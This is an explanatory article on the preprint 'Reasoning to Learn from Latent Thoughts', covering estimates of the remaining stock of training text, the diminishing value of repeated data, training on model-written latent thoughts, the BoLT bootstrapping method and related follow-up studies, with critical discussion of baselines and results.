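# Reasoning to Learn from Latent Thoughts: Inferring the Thinking Behind Text to Pretrain on Less Data

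## The shortage of text and the idea of inferring the thoughts behind it

*Reasoning to Learn from Latent Thoughts* is a machine-learning preprint by Yangjun Ruan, Neil Band, Chris Maddison and Tatsunori Hashimoto, of Stanford University, the University of Toronto and the Vector Institute. It was released in March 2025 and revised that September. The computing power used to train language models is growing far faster than the stock of human-written text, so the paper proposes getting more out of each document. A model infers the reasoning and background knowledge that the document's author left out and states it in ordinary language. Training then uses these "latent thoughts" together with the original text.

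### Some terms

Language models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In English, a token averages about 0.8 of a word. In pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, a model learns by next-token prediction. At each point in an enormous body of text, it assigns a probability to every possible next token. The training procedure then adjusts the model's parameters, its internal numbers, to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. Researchers track progress with a score called the loss, which falls as the model assigns higher probability to real text. They usually measure it on held-out text, which is not used in training.

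Continued pretraining is further training of a pretrained model to predict the next token on a new corpus, such as a few hundred million tokens of mathematical web pages. A chain of thought is a series of intermediate steps that a model writes before its answer. Synthetic data is training text written by a model rather than a person.

### How much text is left

The usual estimate of the supply comes from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI. In *Will we run out of data?*, Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024) estimated the effective stock of public human-written text at about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% confidence interval of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. They gave an 80% chance that models would come to use all of it between 2026 and 2032, with a median of 2028.

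Villalobos and colleagues derive this number in their full paper, first posted in 2022 and later revised. They start with the indexed web, the pages that search engines list. It has roughly 250 billion pages, each with about 7,000 bytes of plain text, at four bytes per token. Allowing for the uncertainty in each figure, that makes around 510 trillion tokens. They judge that only 10% to 40% of this text is good enough to train on after removing duplicates. But developers can train on the same text more than once, and they count this as multiplying the stock by up to five. As a rough check, using a fifth of the 510 trillion tokens three times gives about 300 trillion.

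The date follows from how fast training sets and the web are growing. The largest training sets held about 10 trillion tokens in 2024 and had been growing 2.4-fold a year. Four more years at that pace would bring them to some 330 trillion. The paper puts the web's growth much lower, at between 0% and 10% a year. The date also depends on how developers size their models. Many "overtrain", meaning that they train a smaller model on more text than would be optimal for the computing power used, because a small model is cheaper to run afterwards. Fivefold overtraining brings the projected date forward to 2027, and hundredfold overtraining would have used up the stock in 2025.

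Older papers often repeat the same team's 2022 forecast that high-quality text would run out by 2024. The team dropped that date after other researchers found that carefully filtered web pages can train a model better than curated books and articles do, and that training on the same text two or three times does little harm. The range that replaced it, 2026–2032, is still current, and Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) cites it. It is hard to say how close the leading companies are to the limit, since several of them no longer publish the size of their training sets. Some prominent researchers say that the supply of good text has already run out, which they call "peak data". New web pages have also become a less reliable guide to new human text. Stanford HAI cites an analysis by the firm Graphite in which AI produced just over half of newly published online content from January 2025.

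Pretraining compute is growing 4-fold a year and web text only 1.03-fold, according to *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025). Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), a dashboard last updated in November, gives a higher figure for compute. It estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown 5-fold a year since 2020, doubling every 5.2 months. Under the standard recipe, developers split extra compute about equally between a larger model and more text, so the demand for text rises roughly with the square root of compute. Fivefold growth in compute therefore requires about 2.2 times as much text each year, which is close to the trend Epoch AI found in actual training sets.

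### What a second pass is worth

The simplest response to the shortage is to train on the same text again. Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, trained more than 400 models, with up to 9 billion parameters, to test how well this works. The first few repetitions helped almost as much as new text. A model with 8.7 billion parameters that made four passes over 44 billion tokens ended with a loss only 0.5% higher than that of an identical model that made one pass over 178 billion.

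They summed up their results in a formula for effective data, the amount of fresh text that would have done the same job:

D′ = U + U · R\* · (1 − e^(−R/R\*))

Here U is the number of unique tokens, R is the number of repetitions after the first pass, and R\* is a constant that they estimated at about 15. Four passes are then equivalent to one pass over 3.7U tokens of fresh text, sixteen passes to 10.5U, and forty passes to 14.9U. More repetition cannot raise the equivalent above 16U.

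Newer measurements put the value of repeated text lower. Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, compared each training run on repeated text directly with runs on fresh text instead of relying on a fitted curve. A token on its second pass was worth between 0.87 and 1.02 times as much as a fresh one. The average repeated token fell to half the value of a fresh one after four or five passes when models trained on up to 20 tokens per parameter, and after about ten passes when they trained on 300. The older formula also assumes that repetition can never do harm, which Muennighoff and colleagues acknowledged was a simplification. In the newer experiments, about a quarter of the repeated runs that had a suitable comparison did worse than a single pass over the same text.

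The most important result in Chai and Xiong for a shortage of text is that the best number of passes over a fixed corpus dropped from about 15 for a model of 127 million parameters to 4 for one of 2 billion. If that trend continues, repetition will help least where compute is most plentiful. Their models are tiny next to commercial ones, though, and the training recipe also matters. *Pre-training under infinite compute* reports that standard settings do too little to prevent overfitting on repeated text, and that for its most oversized models the best weight decay, a penalty that holds parameters near zero, was 30 times the customary value. Better recipes may therefore make more passes useful. But Epoch AI's figure of 300 trillion tokens already allows for several passes, so developers can't rely on ordinary repetition to extend that stock once they have used it up.

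### Text as compressed thinking

If no more text is available and rereading helps less and less, the remaining option is to learn more from each reading. People can learn a subject from a tiny fraction of the text that a language model needs, and Ruan and colleagues suggest that this is partly because of how people read. Someone working through a research paper tests its claims, connects them with what they already know and tries to recover how the author got there. The text contains only the compressed end product of the author's thinking, and a model in ordinary pretraining has to predict that end product directly. The paper offers this as one possible cause of the gap between people and models and does not try to rule out others.

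The paper's first illustration is a remark by Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, that "GPT-4 is humanity's butterfly". The sentence is nearly unpredictable on its own, but much easier to predict given a few facts that Hinton knew and left unstated. OpenAI trained GPT-4 on a vast amount of human writing, that writing contains what people have come to understand, and a caterpillar gathers nutrients that later turn into a butterfly.

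The second example is more typical of the training data. It is a rather clumsy web tutorial on principal component analysis, a statistical method that finds the directions in which a set of data points varies most. The tutorial tells readers to shift the data so that their mean is zero because the method fails otherwise, but it doesn't explain why. The researchers prompted OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini to supply missing background and reasoning, and it wrote a thought to go before that passage. The thought explains that with uncentred data, the computed variance reflects where the mean lies instead of how the points spread, so the method finds the wrong directions.

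Later, the tutorial describes the best axis as the one with the largest sum of squared distances between the projected points and the origin. The thought for this passage introduces the covariance matrix, a table of how the variables vary together. It adds that the matrix's eigenvectors give the directions sought, that its eigenvalues give the variance along each, and that the first principal component is the eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue. This follows from the tutorial's description because, for centred data with covariance matrix C and a direction w of length 1, the sum of squared distances is proportional to wᵀCw, which is greatest when w is that eigenvector.

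These two thoughts mostly add textbook knowledge, so "thought" is a loose term for them. Nobody can check whether the tutorial's writer had anything like them in mind, but the method doesn't require that. A thought is useful if it makes the passage easier to predict and helps the model learn more from training. When GPT-4o-mini writes the thoughts, some of its own knowledge enters the training data, so a gain in the smaller model doesn't necessarily mean that it learned more from the tutorial.

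In the paper's notation X is a passage and Z the thought behind it. An ordinary language model learns p(X), the probability of the passage. A latent thought model learns the two together,

p(Z, X) = p(Z) · p(X | Z),

along with q(Z | X), a way of guessing the thought from the passage. Because the thoughts are in ordinary language, one model can learn all of these by next-token prediction, and an existing model can write the first examples.

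On this basis, Ruan and colleagues claim that adding thoughts to a corpus lets a model learn more from it. A 1.1-billion-parameter model trained on text with thoughts from GPT-4o-mini scored 25.4% on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, compared with 5.7% when it trained repeatedly on the raw text alone. The paper also claims that a model can learn to infer thoughts and get better at it by training on the thoughts it infers, which is how their bootstrapping procedure, BoLT, works.

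### Forerunners

Researchers had already been using models to get more training text out of real documents. A model that writes training text from scratch tends to repeat itself, and starting from a real document helps prevent this. In WRAP, which Maini and colleagues introduced in 2024, a model rephrases web pages in four styles: simple language, difficult language, Wikipedia-style prose, and questions with answers. Unlike a paraphrase, a latent thought supplies what the page left out and is kept together with the original text.

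In *Synthetic Continued Pretraining*, Yang, Band and colleagues (2025) generated text that departs further from its source. Band and Hashimoto also worked on the latent-thoughts paper, which has nearly the same motivation. Models fail to retain facts that appear fewer than about a thousand times in their training text, so it is hard to teach them the contents of a small private collection of documents. To address this, Yang and colleagues had a model pick out the entities in a document and write new text about how they relate. The latent-thoughts paper instead ties each piece of synthetic text to the passage it explains, and also examines whether the model being trained can generate that text itself.

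The most closely related work is *Quiet-STaR* (2024), in which Zelikman and colleagues wanted a model to learn to reason from general web text, without question sets or answer keys. *Fast Quiet-STaR* (2025), a follow-up that tries to remove the extra computation of generating thoughts, describes the mechanism. After every token in a passage, the model generates a short thought of fixed length between two learned markers to improve its prediction of the tokens that follow. Reinforcement learning, which is training by reward, strengthens the thoughts that help.

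Both methods learn unspoken reasoning from ordinary text, but Quiet-STaR's goal was a model that reasons better, while Ruan and colleagues want one that needs less training text. Their thought generator sees the passage it has to explain, whereas Quiet-STaR generates each thought from only the preceding words. They also avoid reinforcement learning. The generator can process many passages at once before a training run starts, and the run is then ordinary next-token prediction on a longer corpus.

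## Training on thoughts written by a stronger model

In their first experiment, Ruan and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini (the teacher) write the latent thoughts and trained a much smaller model (the student) on the result.

### From web page to training text

The researchers cut each document into chunks at sentence boundaries. Chunk length varies at random from one to twenty sentences and averages eight. The teacher writes one thought for each chunk, given that chunk and the three before it.

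Besides requests for missing background and step-by-step reasoning, the prompt includes instructions for the teacher to use short declarative sentences, avoid empty remarks that something "is essential", and focus on what the chunk leaves unstated. The last instruction matters because the teacher can see the chunk and could simply repeat it in the thought. The chunk would then be very easy to predict, and the student would learn little except copying.

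Each thought goes into the training text next to its chunk, and a coin flip decides which of the two comes first. Write Xₙ for a chunk, Zₙ for its thought and Cₙ for the text before them. When the thought comes first, next-token prediction trains the model to raise

log p(Zₙ | Cₙ) + log p(Xₙ | Zₙ, Cₙ) = log p(Zₙ, Xₙ | Cₙ),

which is the joint log-probability of thought and text. When the chunk comes first, predicting the thought trains the model to raise

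log q(Zₙ | Xₙ, Cₙ),

the log-probability of the thought given the passage it explains. Special markers open and close every thought, and another marker tells the model which order applies, so that one network can learn both tasks.

The tests in this experiment use only the student's ability to write a thought before the text that follows it, since a model answering a question can't see the answer in advance. Here the teacher still infers the thoughts from finished passages, but a student that learns to do this can later infer them itself.

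To test the student, the researchers show it a few solved problems with the reasoning between the thought markers. They then give it a new question and open a thought for it to continue. In one question, the difference between two consecutive perfect squares is 35, and the student has to find the larger square. Inside the thought, the student writes the difference as (n + 1)² − n² = 2n + 1, finds that n is 17 and calculates 18² = 324. It then closes the thought and answers 324.

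### The experiment

The student was TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion parameters. Ruan and colleagues chose it because its earlier training had not focused on mathematical reasoning, which makes the effect of new training easier to see. They continued its pretraining on FineMath, a collection of web pages rich in mathematical reasoning, with a limit of 480 million unique tokens and a training budget of 8 billion tokens.

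GPT-4o-mini wrote about 2.3 tokens of thought for every token of raw text, so the budget works out as follows:

- 480 million × 2.3 ≈ 1.1 billion tokens of thoughts
- 480 million + 1.1 billion ≈ 1.6 billion tokens in one pass over text and thoughts
- 8 billion ÷ 1.6 billion ≈ 5 passes

Five passes contain about 2.4 billion raw tokens, counting repeats. A model that spends the whole budget on raw text reads 8 billion, or 3.3 times as many. In an appendix, Ruan and colleagues reverse this ratio and write that their method trained on 3.3 times more raw tokens, which contradicts both the arithmetic and their main text.

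The researchers compared the method with four others on the same training budget. The first repeated the 480 million tokens about sixteen times, with early stopping to prevent overfitting. The second trained on 8 billion different FineMath tokens once each, which the researchers expected to set the upper limit on performance. The other two used the rephrasing method WRAP, again with GPT-4o-mini as the writer. For plain rephrasing, it wrote five paraphrases of each document in WRAP's usual styles. For rephrasing with reasoning, it wrote four, and the prompt also asked for detailed reasoning steps. This gave each rephrasing method roughly as much synthetic text as the latent thought method. The researchers left out the original pages for both rephrasing methods because both worked best without them.

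The table gives the percentage of correct answers on MATH, GSM8K (school-level word problems) and MMLU-STEM (multiple-choice questions in science and mathematics). The last two rows are variants of the latent thought method.

| Method | MATH | GSM8K | MMLU-STEM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw text, repeated | 5.74 | 5.76 | 27.31 |
| Raw text, all fresh | 11.18 | 13.27 | 30.63 |
| Plain rephrasing | 11.06 | 12.43 | 31.40 |
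| Rephrasing with reasoning | 19.36 | 21.08 | 34.51 |
| Latent thoughts | 25.38 | 33.59 | 35.87 |
| Thoughts mixed into ordinary text | 22.38 | 20.17 | 33.33 |
| Reasoning outside the thought markers at test time | 20.34 | 22.97 | 31.78 |

The paper's best-known result, the rise from 5.7% to 25.4% on MATH, is measured against the weakest baseline in the table. Plain rephrasing accounts for 5.3 of those 19.6 points. Having the same teacher add reasoning to its paraphrases adds another 8.3, and latent thoughts add the last 6.0. Rephrasing with reasoning therefore accounts for 69% of the gain on MATH. Its share is 84% on MMLU-STEM, where latent thoughts lead by only 1.4 points, and 55% on GSM8K, where they lead by 12.5.

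The comparison with fresh text matters more for the problem of scarce data. The fresh-text model used about 17 times as much unique text as the latent thought model and scored less than half as high on MATH. Even plain rephrasing did about as well as the fresh text. In this setting, GPT-4o-mini's additions to a small corpus helped more than a much larger amount of new text, although some of the benefit may come from GPT-4o-mini's own knowledge.

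### What the format contributes

Ruan and colleagues argue that the gains come mainly from pairing each thought with its passage and keeping the two distinct, and that the quality of the thoughts matters less. To test this, they trained a model on thoughts mixed with randomly chosen chunks of text, without marking which was which. The GSM8K result supports their argument: the score fell by 13.4 points, to slightly below that of rephrasing with reasoning. On MATH, the score fell by only 3 points and was still 16.6 points above that of repeated raw text, so most of the benefit remained without the pairing. Because the test removed both the pairing and the distinction between thoughts and text, it can't show which matters more.

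For the other variant, they made the fully trained latent thought model reason outside the thought markers. Its score on MATH fell to 20.3%, only one point above rephrasing with reasoning, and on MMLU-STEM it did worse than rephrasing with reasoning. Most of the method's lead over good paraphrases therefore depends on letting the model reason in the format it trained on. Training may have taught the model a way of working through problems that the markers trigger. That would be useful, but it isn't quite the same as having learned more from the web pages.

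The tests may have favoured the model trained on latent thoughts, because GPT-4o-mini wrote the reasoning in the example problems with the same prompt that it used for those thoughts. Ruan and colleagues repeated the tests with standard examples from earlier research. The latent thought model held up well, while several baselines did much worse, especially rephrasing with reasoning. The gap widened, so the choice of examples doesn't explain the method's lead.

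Small differences in the table deserve little weight, because it gives only one score per method with no margin of error, and the researchers mention high variability between runs at this scale. The benefit is also clearer in test scores than in loss. *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs* (2026) reports that Ruan and colleagues saw no improvement in loss from latent thoughts on mathematical web text.

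The scores compare training methods on a very small model, so they don't measure the limits of current systems. DeepSeek-R1, a large reasoning model from early 2025, already solved 97.3% of a 500-problem version of MATH.

### Larger models trained from scratch

In September 2025, Wang, Yang and colleagues at Microsoft Research tested a simpler version of the idea, without chunks or a coin flip, at a larger scale. In *Thinking Augmented Pre-training*, they gave an existing model up to the first 2,000 tokens of a document and asked it to simulate an expert's thoughts while analysing that text. They then put the resulting thought, of up to 8,000 tokens, after the document and trained the student on both.

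One document in the paper is a single sentence stating that 890 is the largest positive integer n for which n³ + 100 is divisible by n + 10. A model can do little with the number 890 except memorise it. The thought, which is 1,054 tokens long, shows that dividing n³ + 100 by n + 10 leaves a remainder of −900, so n + 10 must divide 900 and the largest possible n is 890. The student therefore sees 890 again after a derivation that makes it predictable.

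The thought comes after the document, so it can't make the document easier to predict, which is the benefit central to Ruan and colleagues' account of why thoughts help. The student must benefit in some other way, and the simplest explanation is that it learns from the derivations. The thoughts also contain mistakes, and the method has no step for catching them. In a thought about the rediscovery of a rare pheasant pigeon, the generator wrote that pigeons are flightless.

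Wang and colleagues trained pairs of 8-billion-parameter models from scratch on educational and mathematical web pages. In each pair, one model trained on raw text and the other on text with thoughts, for the same total number of tokens. Qwen3-8B, an already trained model of about the same size, generated the thoughts. For the first pair, raw text was plentiful and each model trained on 100 billion tokens. For the second, the researchers limited raw text to 10 billion tokens and trained each model on 40 billion, so the raw-text model made four passes through its corpus while the other made one pass through its longer corpus.

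| Model | GSM8K | MATH | MMLU | Average of five tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw text, plentiful | 19.2 | 9.1 | 26.2 | 26.2 |
| Text with thoughts, plentiful | 50.1 | 21.8 | 46.7 | 43.9 |
| Raw text, limited to 10 billion tokens | 6.7 | 4.8 | 12.8 | 16.6 |
| Text with thoughts, limited to 10 billion tokens | 30.5 | 12.9 | 33.7 | 32.6 |

The gains are large in both pairs, and the limited-text test more closely matches a data wall. Four passes are within the range where Muennighoff and colleagues found repetition nearly as good as new text, so the raw-text model was not an especially weak baseline. But some of the gap comes from the scoring. MMLU questions have four options, so guessing should earn about 25%, yet the raw-text model scored 12.8%. Wang and colleagues count an answer as wrong if their software can't find one in the output, and a model trained on many worked explanations is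 probably better at ending with an answer the software can find.

A later test addresses part of this objection. Wang and colleagues gave both models from the first pair the same further training on 350,000 worked solutions written by DeepSeek-R1, which should have taught both how to set out an answer. The model that had trained with thoughts still did far better on a 2024 edition of AIME, a demanding American mathematics competition, solving 35.2% of the problems compared with 1.0% for the other model.

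"Reasoning to Learn from Latent Thoughts" describes the method as making pretraining three times as data-efficient, measured by the total number of training tokens, thoughts included, that a model needs to reach a given score. This measure excludes the computation used to write the thoughts, which took about 20,000 GPU-hours on Nvidia A100 chips for the 100-billion-token run. Training took about a week on 32 newer AMD chips, or some 5,400 GPU-hours. The A100 is considerably slower, so the two amounts of computation may be closer than the GPU-hours suggest, but writing the thoughts was clearly a large part of the total.

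Wang and colleagues also compared their model with LLaMA-3.1-8B, which Meta trained on 15 trillion tokens, 150 times as many as theirs. Their model scored higher on GSM8K and MATH, but LLaMA scored higher on MMLU, with 57.6% against 46.7%. Thoughts evidently helped mathematical reasoning more than broad knowledge. The selected web pages also favoured mathematics, and the thoughts added to this emphasis because the generator wrote more about mathematics and physics than about other subjects.

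The same team added thoughts during mid-training, which is continued pretraining between the main run and the final tuning. They trained LLaMA-3.2-3B on 40 billion more tokens, either text with thoughts or, as a control, raw text, and then on the same worked solutions as before. The model scored 59.8% on the 500-problem version of MATH with raw text, the same as with no mid-training, and 72.0% with thoughts. The improvement therefore came from the thoughts, not from extra training on web pages.

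When Wang and colleagues replaced the 7-billion-parameter thought generator with a 1.5-billion-parameter one from the same family, the student did better on seven of eight tests, and its score on the MATH problems rose to 75.5%. They suggest that the smaller model's thoughts may suit the student better. A good thought generator evidently need not be the strongest one available, but the result doesn't show that any weak model will do, because both generators had learned to reason from DeepSeek-R1's output.

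### Inserting thoughts into the text

Two studies from 2026 return to placing thoughts inside the document, before the text they explain. In *REER-PT*, Que, Shi and colleagues (2026) add thoughts at no more than one point per 1,000 tokens. They look for sentences that one model predicts poorly, and a second model rejects those that nobody could infer from the preceding text, such as those that introduce an arbitrary name or date. The second model then drafts several thoughts for each remaining point, discards any that give away the coming text and rewrites the rest piece by piece. A thought goes into the corpus only if it makes the text after it easier to predict.

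The notes were selected to reduce perplexity, a measure of how uncertain a model is about the next token, and they lowered it from 18.7 to 17.7 on the original text. Training on the notes had a small effect. Que and colleagues trained two 680-million-parameter models from scratch, one on 523 billion tokens of raw text and one on 542 billion tokens that included the notes. The model trained with notes did better on all eleven tests of knowledge and reasoning, but by no more than 2.1 percentage points. It did worse on all three programming tests, by 1.8 to 2.7 points, apparently because inserting prose into code disrupts its structure.

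These results are much more modest than Microsoft's, but a large effect would have been surprising because only 23 billion of the 523 billion raw tokens, about 4%, received notes. The study also has only one run of each kind, and the model with notes trained on slightly more tokens.

In *Self-Improving Training & Thinking* (2026), first released as *Self-Improving Pretraining*, Tan, Lanchantin and colleagues at Meta inserted thoughts throughout the text used for mid-training. gpt-oss-120b chose where each passage needed a thought and wrote it, and a much smaller student, Llama-3-8B, trained on the result by next-token prediction. In a second stage, the student received the beginning of a passage, wrote its own thought and then continued the text. Reinforcement learning rewarded the student when a judge model found that its continuation matched the original well enough. Finally, the team applied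 ordinary reinforcement learning on mathematics problems.

Meta's *Thinking Mid-training*, a web summary of this work, reports that the average score on five reasoning tests rose 3.2-fold, from 12.0% to 38.4%. As with the rise from 5.7% to 25.4% on MATH, the baseline is weak because that model had no mid-training. A model trained on 10.5 billion tokens of raw text before the final stage reached 16.5%. One trained on the same number of tokens with the teacher's thoughts included reached 34.8%, so those thoughts account for most of the improvement. The stage in which the student wrote its own thoughts added the remaining 3.6 points.

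The method did much less for a stronger student. Qwen3-8B averaged 59.0% on the five tests before any mid-training. Mid-training on raw text lowered its average to 47.4%, and mid-training on text with the teacher's thoughts lowered it to 42.9%. These averages are calculated from the individual test scores and are higher than the ones printed in the paper. Tan and colleagues then ran the reinforcement learning stage with the model writing its own thoughts, and its average recovered to 59.5%, only 0.5 points above where it had started.

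## How a model improves on thoughts it writes itself

Ruan and colleagues point out that a teacher's ability to infer thoughts limits how much a student can gain from them. The method is therefore much less useful for training the most capable model of its time, which has no stronger model to learn from. They try to remove this limit with Bootstrapping Latent Thoughts (BoLT), which trains a model on thoughts it writes itself.

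### Choosing among candidate thoughts

BoLT is a version of expectation-maximization, a statistical method for fitting a model when part of the data is missing. In BoLT, the missing part is the thoughts. The method alternates between an expectation step, which uses the current model to fill them in, and a maximization step, which trains the model on the completed data.

The model being trained is again TinyLlama. It has never written latent thoughts, so BoLT begins with a warmstart, in which TinyLlama learns to write them from a small corpus that includes thoughts written by GPT-4o-mini.

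After that, the simplest loop would be for the model to write one thought per chunk and train on it. But random samples of a model's own thoughts already turn up as often as the model expects, so on average they don't teach it to write different ones. BoLT therefore has the model write K thoughts for each chunk and gives each a weight:

w = p(Z, X) / q(Z | X) = p(Z) · p(X | Z) / q(Z | X)

As before, X is the chunk and Z the thought, and every probability also depends on the preceding text. BoLT then draws one thought, with probability proportional to its weight, and adds it to the training data.

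A thought gets a high weight if it is plausible before the model sees the chunk and makes the chunk easy to predict. Dividing by q(Z | X) lowers the weight of thoughts the model is very likely to write after seeing the chunk, which Ruan and colleagues describe as too obvious. The division also corrects for sampling, because these thoughts already appear more often among the K candidates. A thought that only repeats the chunk has little advantage, because it is about as hard to predict as the chunk.

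Because p(Z, X) equals p(X) · p(Z | X), the weight is also

w = p(X) · p(Z | X) / q(Z | X).

The factor p(X) is the same for every candidate, so the choice depends only on the ratio. Its numerator is how likely the thought should be, given the model's own predictions about thoughts and text. Its denominator is how likely the model actually is to write it. The same network determines both probabilities, and BoLT uses the difference between them to improve the thoughts. If they were always equal, all the weights would be equal and each candidate would be equally likely to be chosen.

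### What the mathematics guarantees

To find the probability of a chunk exactly, the model would have to add up p(Z, X) over every possible thought. That is impossible, so BoLT works with lower limits on its logarithm:

log p(X)
≥ E[log (p(Z, X) / q̃(Z | X))], for a thought Z chosen by weight
≥ E[log ((w₁ + … + w_K) / K)]
≥ E[log w], for a single unselected thought

Here E is the average over random draws, and q̃ is the distribution of the thoughts that BoLT chooses. The last line is the ordinary evidence lower bound, or ELBO. The line above it is a tighter, multi-sample version that Burda, Grosse and Salakhutdinov introduced in 2015 for a different kind of neural network.

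For example, suppose four thoughts have weights of 1, 1, 2 and 4. The weights add up to 8, so the probabilities of selection are 1/8, 1/8, 1/4 and 1/2. The mean weight is 2, and its natural logarithm is 0.69. The logarithms of the individual weights are 0, 0, 0.69 and 1.39, which average only 0.52. The logarithm of a mean is never lower than the mean of the logarithms, so using several samples together gives a tighter bound. Real weights are far smaller because they include the probability of a whole passage, but multiplying all four weights by the same number changes neither the selection probabilities nor the 0.17 gap between 0.69 and 0.52. The estimate from a single set of samples can still exceed log p(X), because the bound holds only on average.

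For a model with fixed parameters, choosing by weight provably gives thoughts that fit the model's own probabilities at least as well as unselected ones do. With an unlimited number of candidates, the chosen thoughts would follow p(Z | X) exactly. The proof doesn't guarantee that retraining will improve the model. Classical expectation-maximization never lowers the probability of the data, but that guarantee requires the exact distribution of thoughts, which BoLT estimates from a few samples.

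The proof also doesn't show that the chosen thoughts are true. If a passage is wrong, a false thought may explain it best. For example, one web page in the corpus is about why water always spirals down the drain in the same direction. GPT-4o-mini wrote a thought that accepts this false premise and credits the Earth's rotation, which is far too weak to control the water in a sink. BoLT did not select that thought, but the weight it uses would favour a similar one if the model gave that thought a high probability and it made the passage easier to predict.

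### Repeated training on the same text

The first experiment tested whether the thoughts improve when the text stays the same. Ruan and colleagues trained TinyLlama for one pass over a warmstart corpus of 240 million raw tokens, to which GPT-4o-mini had added about 550 million tokens of thoughts. This model then wrote four thoughts for each chunk of a separate 1.92-billion-token FineMath corpus, and BoLT kept one of the four.

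The researchers then trained the original TinyLlama again, making two passes over the 1.92 billion tokens and the chosen thoughts, about 13 billion tokens in total. The new model wrote new thoughts for the same corpus, and the researchers repeated the cycle for four iterations. Each iteration started from the same model and used the same raw text and about the same amount of training, so a difference between iterations should come from the thoughts.

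To reduce the effect of variation between runs, the researchers trained five models per iteration and three for each baseline. They used three kinds of test:

- **Fit to unseen text.** They calculated the ELBO on 1,000 held-out FineMath documents, with four thoughts per chunk. It improved through the fourth iteration.
- **Problems with a few worked examples.** Scores on MATH rose through the third iteration and then levelled off.
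- **Problems after fine-tuning.** When each model first trained on the benchmark's own practice problems, MATH scores rose through the fourth iteration. Scores on GSM8K improved clearly in the second iteration and then levelled off.

A rising ELBO is weak evidence on its own that the model predicts text better, because the ELBO also rises when the model gets better at guessing which thoughts it will write. The researchers therefore also measured the loss on the raw text without any thoughts, and it also fell through the fourth iteration. This result compares each iteration with the one before, whereas *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs* compared the method with raw-text training and found no improvement.

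In smaller preliminary experiments, scores on problems with worked examples levelled off after the second iteration. Ruan and colleagues speculate that larger models might keep improving for longer, but this rests on very few observations. The main results use the best score that each run reached at any point in training, which somewhat overstates every model's performance. The full training curves rank the models similarly, with more noise.

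Choosing among more candidates also helped. At the first iteration, the researchers trained three models for each of K = 1, 2, 4 and 8 candidates, and both the ELBO and MATH scores improved with each increase in K. This is the most direct evidence that the selection itself works, because with K = 1 there is nothing to choose from. The experiment varied only the number of candidates, so it doesn't show whether this weight is better than a simpler rule, such as keeping the thought that best predicts the passage.

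### What the baselines control for

Ruan and colleagues also compared BoLT with two baseline models trained only on raw text. One made two passes over the 1.92 billion tokens, as the BoLT models did, but without thoughts. The other trained on as many tokens as a BoLT model, counting the thoughts, which took nearly seven passes over the raw text. BoLT did significantly better than both on MATH, and its advantage on MATH and GSM8K remained after fine-tuning.

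Neither baseline controls for the warmstart. Both train on raw data, according to the instructions for the released code, reproduced in Ecosyste.ms' *Reasoning to Learn by Bootstrapping Latent Thoughts* (2025). Each BoLT model restarts from the original TinyLlama, but it trains on thoughts written by a model that learned from GPT-4o-mini. Some of BoLT's lead over raw text may therefore come indirectly from GPT-4o-mini.

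The comparisons between successive iterations and between values of K don't have this problem, because every model in them depends on the same warmstart, so they are better evidence of self-improvement than the lead over raw text. One exception is the step from the warmstart model to the first iteration, because the amount of raw text also grew eightfold.

The equal-compute comparison also counts only the final training run. The chosen thoughts add about 4.6 billion tokens to the corpus, so with K = 4 candidates for each chosen thought, the model has to write about 18 billion tokens per iteration and score every candidate. A fourth-iteration model also depends on three earlier rounds of training and writing, which the baseline doesn't need.

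Ruan and colleagues argue that this extra work is easier to organise than training. A large training run needs many chips that exchange data constantly, but separate machines can write thoughts independently. The researchers used hardware ranging from H200 data-centre chips to RTX 3090 gaming cards, and Ecosyste.ms lists a default of more than 200 separate jobs. BoLT therefore suits a developer with plenty of computing power and too little text, although it hasn't been shown to be the best use of that power.

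### New text at each stage

Restarting from the original model at every iteration keeps the experiment clean but discards most of the earlier training. In the second experiment, the model kept what it had learned and moved on to new text. After the same warmstart, it trained on four separate parts of FineMath, with 960 million, 960 million, 1.92 billion and 3.84 billion raw tokens, so each stage after the first doubled the total raw text.

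The current model wrote the thoughts for each new part before training on it for two passes. For comparison, the researchers froze the thought generator at an earlier iteration and used it to write thoughts for all the later parts. The models being trained saw the same raw text and all depended on the same warmstart, so this comparison isolates the effect of a better thought generator.

When the generator was updated, the ELBO and the loss on raw text improved faster as the amount of text grew than they did with a frozen generator, and MATH scores were consistently higher. The gap widened at later stages, though by the fourth it was somewhat smaller with standard example problems than with examples written by GPT-4o-mini. Four stages and three runs of each kind are too few to say whether the gap would keep growing. The experiment also compares two sources of thoughts, so it doesn't measure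 how well a model would have done on the same raw text without thoughts.

### Side effects and remaining mistakes

The published examples include a web page with a question about the price of a dryer. The dryer and a washer cost $659 together, and the washer costs $91 less than the dryer. In the first iteration, the model reversed the relationship between the prices, made a subtraction error and arrived at $380. In the second, it worked out the washer's price of $284 but gave it as the dryer's. By the fourth, it correctly gave $375 for the dryer and $284 for the washer.

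This success was hand-picked, and errors also get into the training data. In another self-written thought, the model calculated that cutting four feet off a 12-foot board reduced its length by 66%. The next thought on the same page gave the correct figure, 33.3%.

More worryingly, GSM8K scores with worked examples fell over successive iterations, though they stayed above those of the raw-text baselines. Some fourth-iteration models failed at problems that earlier ones had solved. One problem was to find the average number of fruit roll-ups that two people ate. The model correctly found totals of 48 and 42 and added them to get 90, but then divided by 90 instead of 2, getting 1 rather than 45.

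Ruan and colleagues suspect that training on mathematical pages made the model worse at ordinary language. They tested this on general web text from the DCLM collection, and the bootstrapped models predicted it less well than the warmstart model did. The raw-text baseline trained with more passes over FineMath also did worse than the one with fewer, so the decline can happen without self-written thoughts.

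This explanation is plausible but incomplete. The amount of mathematical training was about the same in all four iterations, so it can't by itself explain a decline from one iteration to the next. The decline might also come from the models fitting the same mathematical text more closely, or from some fault in the thoughts. Fine-tuning removed the decline on GSM8K, which suggests that the models hadn't permanently lost the ability to solve the problems.

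Ruan and colleagues also warn that bootstrapping at a larger scale may amplify a model's biases. The weight is computed entirely from the model's own probabilities, so it can't correct for an error that affects both the thoughts the model writes and the probabilities it assigns them. Each iteration's training data still includes the original text, which should limit how far the model can drift.

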